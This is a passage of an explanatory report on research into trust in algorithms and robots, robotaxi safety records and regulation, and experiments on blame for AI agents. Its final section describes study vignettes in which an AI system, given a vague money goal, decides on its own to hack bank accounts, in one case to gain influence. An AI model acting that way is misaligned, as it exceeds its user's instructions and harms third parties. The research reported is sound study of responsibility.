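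The effect was not always large. In the bigger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Of these, 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen its results and 55% did if they had.

Participants initially expected too much of both the model and themselves. Those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. Seeing results roughly halved both expectations, but it consistently reduced people's confidence only in the model.

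One possible reason is that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. If so, they may have seen a person's error as temporary and the model's as permanent. The model was a fixed formula and couldn't improve, but in the round that counted, its predictions were still more accurate than theirs.

### Following a robot that got lost

In Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), 26 people each followed a robot through an office building to a meeting room. The robot performed badly for half of them. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles before reaching the right one.

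The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot with its emergency sign lit up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, although a doorway marked with exit signs was nearby. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions.

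Only 13 of these people had seen the robot get lost, too few to rule out that as many as one person in five would refuse to follow it. But the researchers also tested 16 others with more serious failures. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the room and a researcher said it had broken down. For others, it pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that only three of all 42 participants used the marked exit.

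Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, concludes in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people tend to overtrust robots. The dark-room result supports this conclusion better than the main experiment does. In the main experiment, participants facing a smoky hallway had a good reason to try another exit, and a robot that can't find a meeting room might still know where the fire exits are. Participants may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

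Later evidence is mixed. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it. But Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) cites an experiment by another group in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Wagner knew of no other test of a physical robot with human evacuees at the time outside his own group's work, so the near-unanimous obedience comes from a single line of research, which he helped to lead.

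### How a little control changes acceptance

The forecasters and the people in the fire could only accept or reject the machine's output, whereas the handler of a partly controllable system can usually intervene. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output.

Participants predicted how high school students had scored on a maths test, as a percentile from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a statistical model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose whether to use the model's predictions or only their own, and the groups differed in how much they could change the model's predictions. This table gives the share who chose the model:

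| Change allowed | Laboratory study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | Not tested |

In both studies, people who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions on average than people who couldn't, because more of them used it.

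A third study, with 818 people, tested whether they would keep using the model after learning how inaccurate the first round of predictions had been. More than 80% of each group chose to use it in some way for the second round. The average errors in that round depended on the method people chose:

- 17.9 percentiles if they adjusted the model by up to 10
- 18.2 if they used the model unchanged
- 20.3 if they adjusted it as much as they liked
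- 24.5 if they used only their own judgment

The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could easily be due to chance, so the small adjustments had no clear effect. Larger adjustments made the predictions worse. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. Comparing the options that the researchers assigned at random is fairer and gives a similar result. People allowed to make limited adjustments were more accurate than those allowed to make unlimited ones.

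The actual control people gained can't explain much of the increase in acceptance. Letting them adjust predictions by 2 percentiles raised acceptance by 21 points, though a change that small hardly matters when the model is typically wrong by 17.5. People also didn't use all the control they had. Those who could adjust by 10 percentiles changed the predictions by 5 on average, and those who could adjust by 2 changed them by 1.3. In the third study, people with limited control were about as satisfied as people with unlimited control.

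People seem to want some say in the result, however small. It is less clear whether just feeling in control would be enough, because every adjustment in these studies did change the prediction. An experimenter could test this by giving people a control that doesn't affect the prediction.

The effect also occurs when the predictions come from a person. In another experiment, letting participants adjust the predictions by 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted an algorithm's predictions from 46% to 69% and the share who accepted another person's from 21% to 41%.

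These results suggest why buyers want a manual mode in a self-driving car, but a steering wheel gives them much more control than the forecasters had. A forecaster allowed to adjust a prediction by 2 percentiles can't do much damage, while a driver who takes the wheel at the wrong moment can cause a crash that the car would have avoided.

Outside driving, too, human intervention can make a good system worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses occurred mainly where the AI was better than the people.

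### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

People who haven't yet seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm calculated that average.

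People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice but only to 149 on the people's. Participants showed the same preference when they predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. On average, 119 researchers in the field predicted the opposite result for the attraction experiment.

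People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still trust it too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely, but they moved only 34% of the way toward it. Experts were even less willing to change their estimates. Seventy professionals in American national security gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the same advice from an "algorithm".

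### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Had people seen it err? | Alternative | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Some had, on the same task | Their own or another person's forecast | Time to think | Seeing errors reduced use |
| Logg and colleagues | No | Advice from other people, or their own forecast | Time to think | Most preferred the algorithm |
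| Dietvorst and colleagues (2016) | They knew its average error | Their own forecast | Time to think | Most used it if they could adjust it |
| Robinette and colleagues | Half had, on a different task | A marked exit | Smoke and an alarm | All 26 followed it |

Whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes explains most of the apparent conflict between Dietvorst's and Logg's findings. Before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or had no clear preference. Others have since cited Dietvorst's work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, a claim Dietvorst didn't make.

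Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task without showing anyone the model's results. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the model, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment, which may also partly explain why experienced professionals resist algorithms.

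Neither factor explains the fire, where people had seen the robot fail and could have relied on their own memory of the building. Wagner thinks that people in an emergency are tense and confused, and react to a robot without considering how well it performs. Experiments by his group support this. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports that in the group's earlier virtual evacuations, where participants sat at a computer with no smoke in the hallway, a single mistake could greatly reduce their trust in a robot.

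But the real robot was also physically present, and it had made its mistake on a different task from the one that mattered. None of these experiments changed only the time pressure, so the emergency is only a plausible explanation.

### How well the findings have held up

Later experiments disagree about whether people punish algorithms more than humans for the same errors. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but relied less on the algorithm than on the human after seeing both make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), participants choosing between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm mostly followed the returns, and they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager. Perhaps people forgive a loss more easily when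 they can blame it on the market.

The broadest recent review, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), is a meta-analysis of 163 studies. It finds that people prefer AI to humans when they think the AI is more capable and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If either condition is missing, they tend to prefer a human. A visible mistake could therefore turn appreciation into aversion by making the system seem less capable.

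This also fits the 2015 experiments, where participants thought that people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but didn't think so about states. The meta-analysis finds that people are more favourable towards physical robots than towards algorithms without a body, which may have contributed to the result in the fire.

The evidence does not support the claim that people generally distrust algorithms. There is better evidence that people use algorithms less after seeing them make errors, but the strength of this effect depends on the task and on what people expected.

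### Repairing trust

A designer can have a system respond to a mistake by apologising, explaining what went wrong, denying responsibility or showing that it has improved. In a 2015 study of timing, 319 people took part in a virtual office evacuation with a robot that had already made a mistake. The robot apologised, promised to do better or gave people an additional reason to trust it. Each approach could restore trust when the robot used it while asking people to follow it again, but not immediately after the mistake. An apology may be easier to act on when people are about to make a decision.

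Apologies and other verbal responses seem to lose their effect if the mistakes continue. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that repeatedly made errors and then apologised, explained, promised to improve or denied responsibility. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Denial was consistently the least effective, while the other three worked about equally well. Calibrated trust should not fully recover in this situation, because a robot that apologises for the same error three times has given no evidence that it will stop making it.

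In *Watch Me Improve*, participants relied less on an adviser as they became familiar with it, but showing them that it could learn from its errors offset this decline. The demonstration also addressed the belief, common among Dietvorst's participants, that models, unlike people, don't learn from their mistakes.

An explanation can make people more willing to follow a machine, whether or not the machine is reliable. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot sent people one way while the crowd went another. More people followed the robot when it explained its directions. The experiment did not test whether explanations repair trust after a failure, but it suggests that a persuasive explanation could restore trust in a robot that is still unreliable.

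Language models worsen this problem because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read the models' standard explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence in each answer, people became better at telling which answers to trust.

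## Robotaxis and the level of risk the public accepts

A passenger in a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, can't correct its steering, and the pedestrians around it never agreed to share the road with it. By November 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator, was providing more than half a million trips a week. Regulators and the public have to decide how much risk to accept before anyone knows precisely how often such cars will kill someone.

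### What makes a risk acceptable

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. He assumed that trial and error had led society to a reasonable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies, so the death rates from those technologies showed what people would accept. He concluded that people tolerate roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation, when the benefits are similar.

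If Starr is right, a robotaxi has to meet two standards, because its passenger has chosen the risk, like the visitor who hired the mare, and a pedestrian has not, like the walker in the lane. But people may also put up with a danger because they have no practical alternative. For example, someone who lives 20 miles from work and has no bus will drive whatever she thinks of the death rate.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported how 76 members of an American civic organisation rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Participants generally thought that current risks were too high, so they had been tolerating risks they did not approve of. They were especially wary of hazards they dreaded, which tended to be uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and of new hazards that nobody understood well. When other researchers repeated the survey almost 40 years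 later, the ranking of risks had barely changed, but dread had become more influential.

Starr may have given too much weight to whether people choose a risk. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of later work by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, suggests that the accepted view of involuntary risks may need revising. Involuntary risks often have other qualities that people dislike, such as the potential to kill many people at once, so it is hard to tell which quality people object to.

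Robotaxis are new and give passengers little control, which should make people less tolerant of them. But a car crash seldom kills many people, and cars are familiar even if the software isn't. A blind passenger gains far more from a robotaxi than someone who owns a car, and so may reasonably accept more risk.

### How much safer people say automated cars must be

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports a Chinese survey that measured people's safety demands without asking them to name a standard. Each of the 499 participants read about either human-driven or self-driving cars and said whether they would accept various risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. For equal shares of the two groups to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

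Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea with 549 people. This table shows how many times safer self-driving cars had to be, on average, for each kind of harm:

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

These ratios are more informative than the absolute risks people said they would accept. Half of the Korean respondents said they would accept human driving only if it killed no more than one person in 100,000 a year, but the actual rate was about eight times as high. Most of them presumably kept using the roads, so their answers describe the level of risk they want rather than the most they will tolerate.

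Lower trust may explain the stricter standard. In another experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined riding with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each exactly as safe as the average driver. They found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. But the students rated their trust and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so the trust ratings may partly reflect their reluctance to accept the risk.

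Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans what minimum level of safety they would require. In their first survey, 1,745 people considered either a self-driving car or a human driver working for a company such as Uber. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. Even when the car avoided 75% or 90% of accidents, fewer people would ride in it than with an equally safe human driver.

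People who thought they drove well demanded more safety from autonomous vehicles. Half the participants believed that if everyone drove as they did, at least 66% of accidents would disappear. Some of them could have been right, because a few bad drivers can raise the average. If nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, so nine of the ten have half the average number.

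The second survey avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. Half placed themselves at or above the 76th percentile, where only about a quarter of drivers can be. Again, those who rated themselves higher demanded a safer car. But the question about the car was confusing, because the survey described a "50% safer" car as one that halved the risk of death, then asked what percentage of drivers the car had to be safer than. Someone who answered 50 to mean half the risk would have been asking for a car only as safe as a typical driver.

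Overconfidence probably isn't the main reason for these demands. In an experiment with 1,925 people, researchers told half of them that most people overrate themselves. This lowered participants' average rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the standard they set for human drivers, but had no measurable effect on the standard they set for self-driving cars. Across both groups, people required a self-driving car to be at the 79th percentile on average, and a human driver at the 68th. Some people may also choose high numbers on any scale, which would explain part of the link between self-ratings and demands.

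More people could die if the public insists on very safe self-driving cars before accepting them. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation projection in which allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver saves hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The projection assumes that the early cars improve through use and that people are willing to ride in them.

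### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Even a modest standard is hard to verify, because deaths are rare compared with the distance people drive. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, another RAND report, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers:

1. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The chance of completing one mile without a death was therefore *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109.
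2. If self-driving cars are exactly as dangerous, their chance of completing *n* miles without a death is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so *R*ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*R*), or about 275 million miles.

In 2024, the American death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

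In Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet is now much larger and makes half a million trips a week. If each trip involves eight miles of driving, including empty miles between passengers, the fleet covers the same distance in about 16 months.

However, a fleet that size will not avoid deaths forever, and each one increases the distance needed for the same confidence:

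| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

The count has to include deaths that someone else caused, because the human rate includes them too. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. With the blog's figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths, this change would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million.

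Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles if their advantage is small. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving it is safer, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 5-billion-mile figure, because the fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance. But for a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, the same formula gives only 78 million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths must drive 275 million miles just to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

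Evidence on injuries accumulates much faster than evidence on deaths. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse. A fleet that injures people 20% less often than human drivers do would need 161 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. A robotaxi company can therefore have strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people while its evidence on deaths is still weak.

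### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the state's request.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

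Cruise employees met officials the next day. Many people at the company already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it aloud to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They planned to rely on the video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. The company also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists.

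The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive officials. Managers had focused on correcting reports that the Cruise car had started the accident. They had some reason to worry, because people can blame an automated car's maker for a crash that another driver caused.

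On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine managers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

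Over the next year Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA, the federal safety regulator. It also admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In December 2024 it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

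### Waymo's safety record

In 2025 Waymo researchers published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The researchers estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. The company has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

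One criticism is that Waymo's own employees made the comparison. Outsiders can check the crashes, because companies must report them to NHTSA, but the mileage comes from Waymo. The crash rates for human drivers depend on an estimate of how many crashes drivers never report. Kalra and Paddock cite research suggesting that about 25% of injuries go unreported. If Waymo had raised the human rate to correct for that, and no correction was needed, an 82% reduction would still be about 76%. Errors of this kind are therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

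Another criticism is that the average human driver is too low a benchmark. The average is useful for judging whether robotaxis make the streets safer overall, because it includes bad drivers and old cars. But a sober passenger choosing between a robotaxi and her own new car would learn more from a comparison with Britain's standard of a "careful and competent" driver.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that robotaxis may be safer but argues that it is too early to know whether they reduce deaths. The mileage calculation supports his view, because 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of what even a perfect fleet would need to drive to show this. The comparison also covered ordinary streets but not freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025. And because it counted crashes, it could not detect dangerous driving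 behavior that had not yet hurt anyone.

### A cat, school buses and a child

On 27 October 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a shop cat popular in the neighbourhood. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Surveillance video that emerged later showed a woman crouching beside the car, apparently trying to coax the cat out, before the car drove off. Neighbours built a shrine, and a member of the city's governing board called for local voters to have a say on driverless cars. Human drivers kill many cats without causing a political dispute, but a human driver might have noticed the woman and waited.

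The cars' behaviour around school buses was a more serious problem, because drivers must stop when a bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Austin's school district counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025, including some after the company had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles over the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, so the cars don't have to leave the road.

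In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day and published an account saying the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo claimed an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate came from the company's own model and assumed the human would have approached at the same speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school during drop-off. NHTSA opened an investigation.

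In the spring, floodwater washed one of Waymo's cars off a road in San Antonio, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software could lead them into standing water.

### Waymo on the freeway

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Passengers had already complained about similar incidents. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up in a work zone with police in pursuit, and that he told his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo."

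Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It resumed the rides in late July after updating the software, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Potter, a video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

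The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the work-zone incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. But a car that fails to recognise a work-zone closure could drive at freeway speed into a lane where people may be standing. The DMV could therefore judge such a repeated error dangerous without waiting for a death.

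Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued freeway tests with trained people behind the wheel. The California ban had no fixed end date. To have it lifted, Waymo had to show that its cars could detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Many riders were evidently undeterred by the earlier incidents. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. Its weekly paid rides grew from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. After the freeway ban, the company opened teen accounts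 in six more cities, so parents can let children as young as 13 ride without an adult.

Those rides show that many people will accept the risk for themselves or their children without the extreme safety margins that survey participants demanded. Starr might have taken the rides as evidence that the risk is acceptable, but they don't show whether a construction worker on US 101 accepts it.

### Did candour decide the outcome?

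A popular explanation is that Cruise lost its business because it hid the dragging, while Waymo survived because it was open with regulators. Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe helps test this explanation because it was more serious than Cruise's and did not lead to a similar accusation of concealment.

| | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A pedestrian died | A pedestrian was seriously injured | No injuries reported |
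| Accusation of misleading regulators about the incident | No | Yes | No |
| Immediate response | Arizona suspended testing | California suspended all driverless permits | California banned driverless cars from freeways |
| Later outcome | Uber closed its Arizona programme | General Motors ended the service 14 months later | City rides continued |

Concealment made things worse for Cruise. The DMV gave misrepresentation as a reason for the suspension, and the criminal case concerned a false report, not the collision. Regulators depend on companies for much of their information about crashes, and the concealment left them unable to rely on what Cruise told them, including its assurances about the repair.

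But the DMV also found that Cruise's cars were unsafe, and it might have suspended the permits for that reason alone. Uber's case shows that a state can stop a company's testing without accusing it of hiding anything. The Waymo ban shows that openness doesn't prevent sanctions, even when nobody is hurt.

The difference between California's two responses may also have a legal explanation. According to Freedom Bunker, the DMV adopted rules in April 2026 that let it impose targeted restrictions on driverless fleets. If it had had those rules in 2023, it might have restricted Cruise more narrowly. The incidents were also very different, since Cruise's car dragged an injured woman along the street and Waymo's touched nobody.

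Waymo has not always been open with the public. Its account of KitKat's death left out the woman beside the car. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) notes that the freeway ban became public six days after it took effect, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it. Neither example amounts to misleading a regulator, but they suggest that a company can survive being less than fully open with the public if regulators still believe what it tells them.

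Concealment explains Cruise's suspension better than it explains the end of its service. Cruise was fined about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the $10 billion that General Motors had spent. The suspension did more harm, because Cruise lost time and customers while Waymo expanded. But General Motors could have kept paying for the recovery, and a more profitable Cruise might have survived the same scandal. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that hiding the dragging made the punishment harsher and the recovery harder.

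### Riders and people who have never ridden

Most Americans are still wary of self-driving cars. In an early 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in one, and only 13% said they would trust it. But in a J.D. Power survey conducted before Waymo's freeway troubles, 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in fully automated cars, compared with 20% of those who hadn't.

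People who already trust the cars are more likely to try them, so this gap doesn't prove that riding creates trust. A better test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group who had never ridden, then ask everyone in the group about their trust a month later. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in and sometimes went on to trust the car too much.

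Riders also learn more about comfort than about safety. Someone who takes 200 five-mile trips has travelled 1,000 miles, while American drivers travel about 92 million miles for each death. She can learn almost nothing about the chance of a fatal crash from arriving safely, but she can learn more about frequent faults, such as sudden braking or stopping in the wrong place.

People who have never ridden learn about the cars mainly from the news, which can mislead them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while crashes per million miles fell. For example, if a fleet drives ten times as far and its crash rate falls by 70%, it has three times as many crashes. A resident who reads about each crash may think the cars are getting more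 dangerous, even though each mile is safer.

Companies may add to the problem by advertising safety. Shariff and colleagues describe research in which people awarded larger punitive damages when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did. People react especially badly when something meant to protect them does harm. A company that promises to save lives may therefore face more anger after a crash than one that promises a cheap and convenient ride.

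### Whether one company's crash harms the others

In AAA surveys that Shariff and colleagues cite, the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, shortly after the Tempe crash and a fatal Tesla crash. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so the increase suggests that the crashes damaged the reputation of the whole technology.

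The Cruise crash had no such visible effect. The share of drivers who were afraid fell from 68% in early 2023 to 66% in early 2024, a few months after the crash, and to 61% in 2025. In San Francisco, where the crash happened, polls by the local political group GrowSF found that support for robotaxis rose from 44% of voters in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Waymo's cars became a familiar sight in the city during that time, which may have outweighed any harm Cruise did to public support.

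Experiments give more reason to expect one system's failure to reduce trust in others. Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that a government algorithm's mistake made people more suspicious of other algorithms than an official's mistake made them of other officials. People may see algorithms as interchangeable. But participants knew nothing else about the algorithms, whereas San Francisco residents could watch Waymo's cars every day and distinguish them from Cruise's.

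Regulators also treated the companies differently. California suspended Cruise in 2023 but let Waymo continue, and the state's freeway order of November 2026 applied only to Waymo. Tesla began offering driverless rides in San Antonio on 9 November, and by then had more than 1,500 automated vehicles registered in Texas, up from 42 in May, according to KEDT. A company's failure can even help its competitors, because passengers who still want a robotaxi have to use another company.

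## Experiments on blame and delegation with AI agents

A robotaxi passenger chooses a destination and can roughly guess how the car will get there. Someone who uses an AI agent may set only a broad goal, and the agent may pursue it in a way the user never considered. Researchers have tested whom people blame when this goes wrong, and whether people ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves. Records from coding agents give evidence of how closely users supervise the agents in practice.

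### An AI system that hacks a bank

All five of Carro and Lagnado's studies use versions of one story. A bank and its clients lose millions of dollars after someone hacks hundreds of accounts. The story also involves a widely available AI system and an ordinary user, Henry Brown. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

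In the first study, 50 people read that Brown asked the system to "generate money quickly" and that it decided by itself to hack the accounts. Average blame was 78 out of 100 for the system and 45 for Brown. Participants thought the system could foresee the outcome better than Brown could. Of the explanations they gave for their ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foresight and 20% mentioned autonomy.

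The second study varied who chose the goal and the means. Brown's blame fell from 87 when he ordered the hacking to 50 when he asked only for money, and it was 49 when the system chose the goal too. In that last version, Brown told the system that he wanted funds for a political campaign but didn't ask it to do anything, and the system decided that money would increase its influence.

Ratings of Brown's blame averaged 49, but they varied widely. Their standard deviation was 35 points, compared with roughly 29 if the answers had been spread evenly over the whole scale. Many participants must therefore have thought him almost blameless, while many others blamed him heavily.

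### When the machine gives the orders

Another 160 people read versions in which the AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Combining these ratings with the earlier ones shows how much blame a person and a machine got in the same role:

| Role | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
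| Decides to hack after a request for money | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the person 20 to 40 points more than the machine in every role. Acting on orders lowered the machine's blame by more than 25 points, but the person's by only 7. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the machine as less autonomous, and so less able to depart from its instructions.

In the swapped story, however, participants may have blamed Brown for following an order from a chatbot, which nobody has to obey. A fairer comparison would put the AI system in a role where people normally obey it, such as assigning shifts at a warehouse. The swapped versions also used a separate, older sample, with an average age of 45 instead of 38, so differences between the groups may have affected the results.

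Franklin's experiments on cars found the opposite, with participants blaming self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same mistake. But those drivers made errors, whereas the hacker committed a deliberate crime. People may expect more competence from machines and more moral restraint from humans. Other research Carro and Lagnado cite is mixed. Participants blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision in farming, but blamed robots more in a moral dilemma when the robots did not make the utilitarian choice.

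### Adding a developer and dividing the system

In the fourth study, the AI system's developer was at fault. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where he asked only for money, the developer had not tested the system adequately. Brown had also gone grocery shopping while the system worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it continuously.

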